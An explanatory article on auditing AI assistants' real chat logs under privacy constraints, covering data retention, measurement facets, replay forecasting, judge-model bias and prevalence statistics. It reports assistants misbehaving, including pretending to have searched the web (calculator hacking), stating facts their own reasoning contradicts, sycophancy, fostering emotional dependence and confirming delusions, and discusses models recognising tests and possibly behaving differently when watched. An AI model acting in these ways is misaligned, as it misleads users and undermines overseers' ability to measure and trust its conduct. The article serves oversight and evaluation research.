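# Auditing an AI assistant's real conversations while protecting users' privacy

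## What chat logs hold and why auditors want them

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks such as editing files or searching the web, and the companies that run them keep records of these exchanges. A production log is the stored text of a real conversation between a user and an assistant, together with metadata, or facts about the conversation. "Production" means that the assistant is a live service rather than a test version. An audit of production logs examines a set of these records to find out how the assistant behaved, usually to compare that with what its maker promised. The records also contain users' private information, so the auditor has to learn about the assistant while learning as little as possible about its users.

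### What a log contains

A chat log holds more than the messages a user sees. It usually begins with a system prompt, hidden text in which the company or a business customer gives the model instructions for the session. When the assistant uses a tool, such as a search engine or a calendar, the log includes the tool call (the request the model sent) and whatever came back. Many models also write a chain of thought, working text that they produce before the answer and that companies mostly keep from the public. The metadata typically include the model version, the time, the account and its subscription type, and any feedback, such as a thumbs-down.

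Chat logs can also hold data from connected apps. When a ChatGPT conversation draws on data from an outside app the user has linked, OpenAI stores that data with the conversation, and disconnecting the app later does not remove it. For example, if a user asks about next week's appointments, the log can include the appointments themselves.

An auditor often needs all of this to judge a single reply. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks for a diet to lose ten kilos in a month, and the assistant supplies one with a few cautions. The reply might be acceptable for an adult. But the auditor needs the company's estimate of the user's age, which is metadata, and the system prompt, which may have set the assistant up as a fitness coach. The auditor also needs the earlier messages, where the user may have mentioned that they had stopped eating lunch.

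### How long companies keep the records

The company that runs the assistant holds the logs, and how long it keeps them depends on the kind of customer. OpenAI keeps a consumer's ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days unless it has a legal duty to keep them or has removed the details that identify the user. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30 days for consumers' deleted chats. Under an October 2025 version of that notice, Anthropic could keep chats for up to five years if the user let it use them to improve its models.

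In a business workspace, much of the control over conversations passes to the employer. OpenAI's revised terms of May 2026 let workspace administrators view, export and delete their users' conversations and control how long the workspace keeps its data, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI also reserved the right to keep deleted conversations for more than 30 days where it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

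Software developers reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another. By default, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains nothing, and the company keeps other material longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* has required 30 days' retention for one group of models, chosen for their capabilities, on every platform that offers them.

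An auditor who asks in December for API conversations from the spring will therefore find that most have been deleted, while some consumer chats from the same period may be kept for years.

### What an audit against a specification has to show

A behavior specification is a document a company publishes to describe how its assistant should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls Claude's a "constitution." An auditor can check conversations against these documents, but they consist largely of principles, with no method for counting breaches.

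The rules for teenagers are a good example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, the company turned the Model Spec's principles for treating users under 18 into age-specific provisions in its safety policies. For example, the model should not engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. OpenAI then tested the model on difficult examples derived from real use, in six categories that include self-harm and eating disorders. The new model scored higher than its predecessor in all six. But because OpenAI had picked hard cases, it warned readers not to take the scores as estimates of how often the conduct occurs in typical use.

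A test score alone can't show how often an assistant fails in real use, because that also depends on how often users send prompts like those in the test. Suppose an assistant fails 5% of a set of hard prompts. If prompts like these make up one in 1,000 of teenagers' conversations, they lead to about 5 failures per 100,000 conversations. If they make up one in 20, they lead to about 250, even though the test score is the same.

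An audit has to measure prevalence, the share of conversations in which a given behavior occurs. This requires counting the conversations to which the rule applies and the breaches among them. The audit also needs some measure of how often the person or model judging the conversations is wrong, and an account of the conversations that were never available.

### Why test prompts fall short

Most testing of assistants still uses prompts that evaluators write themselves or collect because they are difficult to handle. This is the right method for dangers so severe that nobody should wait for them to appear in real use, and real logs can't replace it. It works much less well for estimating how assistants ordinarily behave.

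*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well challenging prompts and an ordinary sample of real conversations predict changes in a new model's misconduct. The researchers work at OpenAI, so they could check forecasts made before a model's release against what its users then encountered. They looked at kinds of misconduct whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong, predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The ordinary sample, replayed with the new model writing the last reply, predicted it 92% of the time. The comparison covers only the kinds of forbidden content for which the challenging prompts existed.

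Testing a model requires knowing what to look for. Anthropic gave this as a reason for building Clio, a tool that has a model read conversations and releases only group descriptions and counts. Its early finds, reported in *Clio* (2024), included a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, in which no single conversation broke the rules. OpenAI unexpectedly found that GPT-5.1 was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. It is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for that in advance. The behavior occurred in the later GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 35 per 100,000, so even a thousand typical prompts would produce only about 0.35 cases on average.

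Written tests also tend to be short. Conversations touching on self-harm or violence are among those that worry OpenAI most, and typically no single message in them reveals what the user intends and the danger becomes clear only from the whole exchange. Evaluators can script long conversations, and OpenAI does test on some, but the script needs a believable person who reacts to what the assistant has just written, and a real log already has one.

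### Models that recognise a test

Another issue is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that can do this might behave well when tested and differently in real use. It might also behave badly in a test because it classifies the situation as fictional.

Researchers measure models' ability to recognize tests in two ways. One is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than the same company's older models. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's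 traffic.

Williams and colleagues had access to real traffic and found a starker contrast. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The signs of a test were often crude, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

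The other way is to search a model's chain of thought for remarks that it is in a test. In OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for conduct such as scheming or cheating on a task, GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. Newer models make them more often. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found them in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that it "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" (quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz infers that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being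 tested, but one comparison is too little evidence for that.

Evaluators cannot hide the cues of a test just by telling the model that it is live. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this in a system prompt still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. The UK's AI Security Institute used its own staff's real coding sessions as a baseline, and its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so the task itself is a clue. Replaying real work helps but does not remove every cue. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from a mixture of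 models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), however, reports similar levels of such remarks in the model's safety tests and in live traffic, except in tests with jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals). The developer adds that a model may be aware without mentioning it. Awareness also doesn't prove that a model behaves differently. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than its predecessor. The difference was still about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness.

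It is still unclear how much models change their behavior when they recognise a test. Real logs are useful regardless, because an evaluator with only test results cannot rule out such a change, and most real conversations are not tests.

### Who stands to lose

The records that best show how an assistant behaves are the ones in which people confide. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 32% of those who use AI said they had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena such chats. The exact figures deserve some caution because DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, including its own chatbot, and did not weight the answers from its online panel. Better-informed users might confide almost as much. In *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, Gross (2026), who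 used to audit platforms for legal compliance and read privacy policies as a lawyer would, admits to still telling Claude things that Gross would not say out loud.

Users can be harmed if their conversations are exposed to an employer, a relative or a court. But they also need someone to check those conversations, because they are the people a badly behaved assistant harms.

An audit puts the company's secrets and its users' trust at risk, and the company may not like the findings. It also cannot fully promise confidentiality. Gross recounts that in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase. In January 2026 another judge upheld a separate order to hand over chat records. Litigants can also ask for any extra copies that a company makes for an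 audit.

The logs contain a business customer's own documents and often those of its clients, to whom it may have promised confidentiality. The customer may also have written the system prompt that caused the problem auditors are investigating.

An outside auditor's reputation depends on evidence that the audited company holds. If the company picks the conversations, the auditor may certify a flattering selection. Public data can partly solve this problem. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication, as a substitute for private logs. Forecasts of misconduct rates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. OpenAI found that WildChat did worst on more technical misconduct and on misconduct that arises when the model uses tools,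 where real use has changed most since those conversations were collected.

A regulator that doesn't examine the logs has to rely on what the company tells it. If it collects them, it also holds people's private conversations, and 48% of DuckDuckGo's respondents had no trust at all in the US government to protect their data.

### The order of the work

An audit that tries to respect all these interests goes through roughly the following steps, though in practice the early ones overlap.

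1. The auditor turns a rule from the behavior specification into a question that a reader of the logs can answer.
2. Auditor and company choose the conversations, and record which ones they had to leave out.
3. They establish that data-protection law allows the use they have in mind.
4. The company removes names and other personal details from the transcripts.
5. Whoever runs the analysis releases results about groups of conversations only, and withholds groups that are too small.
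6. Where the risk calls for it, they add random noise to the published figures, which puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about one person.
7. The company gives outsiders some way of examining the logs or putting questions to them, as Anthropic began to do in a 2026 pilot.
8. Someone other than the company checks that the logs are genuine and that the published results really come from them.

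## Turning a rule of conduct into a question the logs can answer

"Do not flatter the user" is a sensible rule for an assistant, but it is too vague for readers to count breaches of it reliably. Each reader has to decide whether "great question" is flattery, whether praise for a good essay is, and how to treat conversations in which the user only wanted a spreadsheet formula and got one. Two readers will decide differently, so their counts will differ even when they read the same conversations.

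The auditor therefore rewrites the rule as a facet, a question that a model answers about every conversation in a sample. The term comes from Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes open-ended facets, such as "what task is the user working on?", and facets with fixed answers. The software groups similar open-ended answers into clusters, and a model names and describes each cluster. Fixed answers only need to be counted. Some facets, such as the number of messages the user sent, don't require a model.

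### Writing the facet

Researchers call flattery of this kind sycophancy, an assistant's habit of telling people what they want to hear. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a classifier (here, a model with instructions for sorting conversations) looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly whatever the person wanted to hear. These can come apart. An assistant might be sparing with praise and still cave in at the first objection, so an auditor who wants to know what is going wrong would give each its own facet. For caving in, the question might be "When the user objected to an assessment, did the assistant change it?", with these answers:

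- Not applicable: the assistant assessed nothing, or the user did not object.
- It kept the assessment.
- It changed the assessment after the user supplied a new fact or argument.
- It changed the assessment although the user supplied neither.
- Cannot tell: something the answer depends on, such as an attached file, is missing from the record.

Only the fourth answer is a breach. The third covers cases where the assistant changed its mind for a good reason, which a yes-or-no question would mix with flattery. "Cannot tell" is a separate answer so that conversations with missing files aren't counted as free of breaches.

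"Not applicable" matters most because it determines how many conversations the auditor divides by. Anthropic drew a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. People asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of those. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, or roughly 3,400, which is 0.5% of the 639,000. The smaller percentage mostly reflects how many people were asking for something else. It also isn't the rate of all sycophancy, because the study did not look for sycophancy in other conversations, such as those where people ask for opinions on their poems or code.

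The auditor also has to decide how much evidence an answer needs. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Claude models to list the values expressed in 308,210 conversations from February 2025, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". The study started with 700,000 conversations and kept those that called for judgment rather than facts, a sorting step that human reviewers found 94% accurate on a sample. The models could infer the assistant's values from what its replies emphasised, but to protect users' privacy they could record only the values that users had stated outright. They found no assistant values in 1.4% of conversations and no user values in 54.9%. Huang and colleagues note that this gap makes sense given the different instructions. It isn't evidence that Claude has more values than its users.

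The same study, for example, used a fixed-answer facet to classify how Claude responded to the user's values. The six answers ranged from strong support to strong resistance, with a separate "no values" option for conversations with no values to respond to. One of the six was "reframing", in which Claude acknowledged a concern and then offered another way of looking at it. Without that option, the model labeling the conversations would have had to label a tactful redirection as support or resistance, and either label would distort a count of flattery.

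### What a transcript can show

Many rules are about things a transcript usually doesn't show, such as whether a claim was true, what happened to the user afterwards or why the assistant answered as it did. A transcript only shows the assistant's conduct.

Some rules depend on facts that the logs don't contain. A conversation about a planned restaurant doesn't show whether the restaurant will fail, so a model reading it can't check whether the assistant's praise was deserved. Often the auditor can ask about something in the text instead. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is agreeing, based on a one-sided account, that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The judging model can detect this without information about the partner, by checking whether the assistant gave a confident verdict after hearing only one side. Williams and colleagues take a similar approach to OpenAI's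 category "fabricated facts", which covers replies that present something as true when the assistant's own chain of thought indicates that it is not. Sincere mistakes don't count, however much damage they do. Even with this restriction, fabricated facts were the most common of their 20 categories in GPT-5.4's traffic, at 322 per 100,000 replies.

Sometimes a conversation contains evidence that contradicts the assistant. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. The assistant named a different earthquake and repeatedly insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. A model reviewing the exchange could detect a problem from the user's objections and the outdated sources.

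Intent is harder to judge from logs. Definitions that depend on it, such as that of fabricated facts, require the chain of thought, which outsiders rarely get, and they work only while models write down what they are doing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had a model grade the same replies with and without the reasoning. Without it, the average error in estimating rates of misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor of flattery can mostly ignore intent, because if the assistant dropped a sound assessment when the user got annoyed, it hardly matters to the user whether the assistant was trying to please.

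A transcript can usually show only a risk of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ways the assistant might disempower people by distorting their picture of reality, making their moral judgments for them or taking over decisions that ought to express their own values. They could not see what users' values were or what most of them went on to do. So they rated each conversation's potential for harm, from none to severe, and looked separately for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted.

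Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048%, and signs that users had taken actions at odds with their values appeared in 0.018%. The researchers looked for actual harm wherever the potential was at least moderate, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues treat the figures for actual harm as lower bounds, which is reasonable because someone who regrets sending a breakup message may never return to tell the chatbot, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory won't express regret.

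The judge should therefore also read what came after the reply. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, in wording that could have meant cells or whole rows. The assistant supplied code that deleted whole rows without asking which the user meant. The mistake was clear only after the user ran the code and reported that everything was gone.

Sheahan used such reactions as a search method and found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. I would expect this method to work badly for flattery, because people often like being told they are right. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest this too, since among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

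### Reading old replies and replaying old prompts

Reading the logs shows what users received, but it is a poor way to compare two models because people may have asked them different things. Replay avoids this problem by giving a new model the old conversations.

The fullest account is the June 2026 paper by Williams and colleagues. The software picks user messages at random from recent traffic and cuts each conversation off after that message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades it using a fixed prompt for each kind of misconduct. The share of bad replies is the forecast for how often the new model will give them after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to measure how far off the forecast was.

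Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live service. They estimate that a perfectly faithful set-up would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5.

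Replay also needs to predict rates better than simply assuming that they will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall, but it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases an auditor would most want to know about.

One of the three exceptions, OpenAI's category "emotional reliance", is close to flattery. It covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the assistant. The replay suggested that the rate would fall slightly, from 12.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 10.6, but it rose to 32.1. It is unclear whether the replay's design caused the error. Replay regenerates a single reply, while dependence builds up over many, and Sharma and colleagues found that potential for reality distortion usually escalated during a conversation. But in preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues saw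 no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Tools make replay harder still, because a model that edits files or sends messages can't safely repeat those actions on live systems. For 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools' responses. Without extra information, it imitated them poorly. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could draw on the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses.

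Anthropic used replay for a different purpose, to test whether newer models were less sycophantic. It took guidance conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, all of which users had shared through the feedback button. It then had new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own, a technique called prefilling. The test is deliberately hard, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that sycophancy halved in real use, because Anthropic had selected conversations in which older models were sycophantic.

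### What the published rates count

Each of these studies has produced rates for real use, and it is tempting to line them up.

| Study | Records | Conduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude.ai conversations calling for judgment, February 2025 | Strong resistance to the user's values | 3.0% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 76 per 100,000 conversations |
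| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT replies by GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 per 100,000 replies |
| Williams and colleagues | The same | Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 per 100,000 replies |
| Williams and colleagues | The same | Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 32.1 per 100,000 replies |
| Anthropic | Claude.ai guidance conversations, March–April 2026 | Sycophancy | 9% of conversations |

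Claude's rate of 76 per 100,000 conversations and ChatGPT's rate of 5.2 per 100,000 replies both roughly concern delusions, but they don't show that Claude is fifteen times worse, because the units differ. If conversations averaged ten replies and each bad conversation contained one bad reply, ChatGPT's rate would be 52 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic's category also includes fabricated information, and the judges were different models with different instructions.

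OpenAI's three figures for sensitive conversations measure what the assistant did, not how many users are in crisis. Estimates of how many users are in crisis are much larger. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300.

An average can also hide which topics have the most problems. Anthropic's overall rate of 9% rose to 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the total. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if Claude treated everyone the same way as before.

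### How a facet misleads

In August 2026 Anthropic published the guidance it had written for outside researchers on reading the output of Anthropic Insights. It is unusually frank.

The first problem is that a facet can force an answer. If it asks what was wrong with Claude's behavior in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong every time. Anthropic illustrates this with a made-up facet about users' attitudes to running, where Claude concludes that a person asking for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. A facet about harm likewise produces clusters in which every conversation appears to have a problem, even though most were ordinary. As in the flattery example, the remedy is to allow an explicit answer of "not applicable" or "nothing notable". Alternatively, a separate classifier can first pick out the conversations worth asking about.

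Cluster names also tend to be harsher than the clusters' contents. Ordinary agreement becomes "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats becomes "overconfidence". Part of this comes from the prompt, which tells the model that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". That was reasonable for a tool used partly to find abuse, where missing a case is worse than flagging a false one, but it is a bad instruction for measuring prevalence. Anthropic adds that Claude tends to do the same even without the instruction. The two effects accumulate because one model call describes the conversation and another summarises the descriptions.

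Clusters also change from run to run, even on identical data, so a cluster called "excessive praise" could be 20% larger this month without the conduct having become more common. If Claude describes the same conduct in two ways, it may end up in two clusters, and a rare kind of conduct may share a cluster with something unrelated. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that about a tenth of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic advises measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using clusters to see what those categories contain.

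The published accuracy figures for Clio don't help with this, because they measure how well it identifies what conversations are about. When Anthropic tested Clio in 2024, it reconstructed the mix of topics in 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, and in a second set on worrying subjects with 84% accuracy. Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The closest test of judgment compared Claude's ratings of how harmful those 200 conversations were with people's ratings. The rank correlation was 0.84, so the two put the conversations in much the same order. That doesn't show they would use the same threshold for calling a conversation harmful, and any count of harmful conversations depends on that threshold. Anthropic now says nobody should cite the published figures in support of clusters about model behavior or users' emotions.

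Researchers can't catch a bad question in the usual way, by reading some of the conversations behind the answers, because nobody is allowed to read them. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over weeks, but repeating the privacy review for every draft would have made the outside studies unworkable. The outside researchers instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check each answer against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's leaning towards casual and creative use. In one of the three studies, Anthropic withheld a facet because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

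This could happen to the flattery facet. In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A question about what the assistant did after the user objected would get "not applicable" nearly every time and seem to work perfectly. Its problems would show up in a longer conversation, such as a forty-message argument about a database design in which the user objects six times and is right four times.

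### The company's own model as judge

In most of these studies, the judge came from the same company as the assistant. Claude judged Claude, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the GPT-5 series. This makes sense because the conversations stay on the company's systems and a strong model judges better than a weak one. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models as judges and found that the newer ones rated severity more like human experts did and found more of the real problems.

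A judge model trained in the same way as the assistant may be too lenient about the assistant's faults. For flattery, this worry has some support. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind of model that scores replies during training, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. But Anthropic's guidance describes the opposite error, in which Claude finds fault too readily. I don't think anyone can predict which error will be more common for a given facet, so someone has to measure it.

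Swapping the judge for another model from the same company is a weak check for bias. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI judge found misaligned conduct, and they acknowledged that the judge might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the ranking with OpenAI's older o3 as judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed places. The ranking was stable, but both judges could easily share a bias in favour of OpenAI's models. Their comparison with Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, is more reassuring because the 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost the same order.

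In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a Google model to sort chatbot replies into seven categories. The data covered about 47,000 turns of conversation with three chatbots, some donated by users and some from a four-week study. Two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand. The model's agreement with them was 0.70 and 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers agreed with each other at 0.66, so the model was about as consistent with them as they were with each other. A Claude model then relabelled a fifth of the data and chose the same category as the Google model for 75.6% of replies.

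The Google model had a serious weakness in one category that those averages don't show. It recognised only 29% to 34% of the replies in which the chatbot had pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, though it was usually right when it applied the label (85% to 92%). If those figures held for the whole collection, the true rate of such replies would be around three times the reported one. Chu and colleagues therefore present their rates as lower bounds. In an audit of flattery, this error would be particularly unfair to the assistant, because pushback is evidence against flattery.

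### Counting something rare

A classifier's mistakes matter far more when the conduct is rare. Suppose that 25 of 250,000 conversations contain it, a prevalence of 0.01%, and that the classifier flags 90% of the true cases (its detection rate) and 1% of the ordinary conversations (its false-alarm rate). It will flag about 22 of the true cases and about 2,500 ordinary conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. An auditor who published the flagged share as the prevalence would report 1%, about a hundred times the true figure.

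Someone who knows both error rates can correct for them. The flagged share consists of the true cases that the classifier caught and the ordinary conversations it got wrong:

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the flagged share is 1.0089%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.0089%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.01%, which is the right answer.

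The estimate is sensitive to small errors because the formula subtracts one number from another that is almost identical. Suppose the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 1% when it is really 1.01%. The classifier flags about 2,547 conversations, and the formula gives 0.021%, or 53 conversations. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point has doubled the estimate. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.99%, the estimate is slightly below zero.

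To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0001², or about 3.8 million, labelled conversations. That is fifteen times as many as the audit covers, and labelling them at a minute each would take one person about 35 working years. They would also have to come from the same traffic as the audit, because the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of creative conversations and 2% of technical ones, its false-alarm rate would be 0.8% on a collection that is four-fifths creative and one-fifth technical, and 1.4% on one that is two-fifths creative and three-fifths technical. This is another reason not to apply a figure measured on WildChat to the audit.

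This audit would fail even if we knew the false-alarm rate exactly. If the rate were exactly 1%, the number of false alarms in 250,000 conversations would still vary by chance by about 100 in either direction, which is too much to detect the 22 real cases from the total number of flags.

Common conduct is much easier to measure. If the same classifier examined 38,000 guidance conversations of which 9% were truly sycophantic, it would flag 9.01%, because its misses and false alarms would nearly cancel out. A false-alarm rate of 1.01% would barely change that result. Anthropic's 9% could still be wrong if its classifier applies a different standard of sycophancy than a sensible person would, but small changes in the false-alarm rate affect it far less than they affect a rate of 0.01%.

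Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is closer to the fragile kind. If their method wrongly rated even 0.05% of conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the figure. They report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale, but that would include moderate cases the model rated as severe. The error bars around their rates reflect sampling error but not classification mistakes. The descriptions of what Claude said in the severe cases leave little doubt that the conduct exists, but its frequency is less certain, even to within a factor of about two.

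### Reviewing the flagged conversations

Auditors usually solve this by having someone review the 2,520 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, rather than estimating the number of false alarms and subtracting it. About 22 conversations remain. Dividing that number by the 90% detection rate brings the estimate back to 25, and the calculation no longer depends on the false-alarm rate.

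The detection rate still matters, and reviewing flagged conversations doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. There are two or three missed cases among more than 247,000 unflagged conversations, so a reader would have to read roughly 100,000 to find one. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the detection rate from known examples, either written for the purpose or volunteered by users, and hope that they resemble real cases. Sharma and colleagues had a cheap model screen out irrelevant conversations before a stronger one rated the rest. Their checks suggest that the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so it probably discarded about one in ten before the stronger model could rate them.

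If people do the reviewing, they read about 2,500 private conversations in full to confirm 22 real cases, and in the other 99% the assistant did nothing wrong. These conversations are also more sensitive than a random sample, because a classifier for flattery will pick out people asking, for example, whether to leave their husbands. Reading a random 500 of the 2,500 would leave most of these users' conversations unread, but it would find only four or five real cases, too few for a useful estimate.

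Anthropic avoided this in its sycophancy study by manually checking the classifier only on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button with permission to review them. But those users are not typical. If people press thumbs-up more often when Claude flatters them, as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest they might, sycophancy will be overrepresented in the shared conversations.

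A second model can do most of the reading instead. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 2,520 conversations to about 45, of which 20 would be real, and a person could read those in an afternoon. The combined detection rate would drop to 81%. But the mistakes probably won't be fully independent, because sarcasm or roleplay that misled one model will often mislead another, particularly one from the same company. Many more than 45 conversations will then reach the human reader. The auditor can estimate how many by first running both models on public conversations, though the same doubts about WildChat apply. The auditor and the company should agree on a limit before anyone opens a private conversation.

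## Choosing conversations and accounting for those left out

An auditor with a well-written facet and a reliable judge can still report the wrong rate by reading the wrong conversations. The auditor decides how to draw the sample, but some conversations will already be missing because of deletion, contracts or privacy settings, and a larger sample won't recover them.

### Ways of drawing a sample

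In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of breaches in the sample is a fair estimate of their share of all traffic. This is the usual design for measuring prevalence, and it suits an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. The Stanford study *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used 249,834 conversations drawn at random from the Claude.ai website.

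The auditor still has to decide whether to sample messages, conversations or users. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages, so a conversation with forty user messages was forty times as likely to supply an item as a conversation with one. This is the right method for estimating the share of replies that show the conduct, but an auditor who wanted to know how many people had encountered it would have to sample users.

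A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups and draws a set number from each, which helps when a small group matters. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Most used it on only a few days, so a random sample of users would have contained few regulars. The researchers instead drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one up to fifty or more. Because this sample heavily overrepresents regulars, they drew a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to describe Copilot's traffic as a whole.

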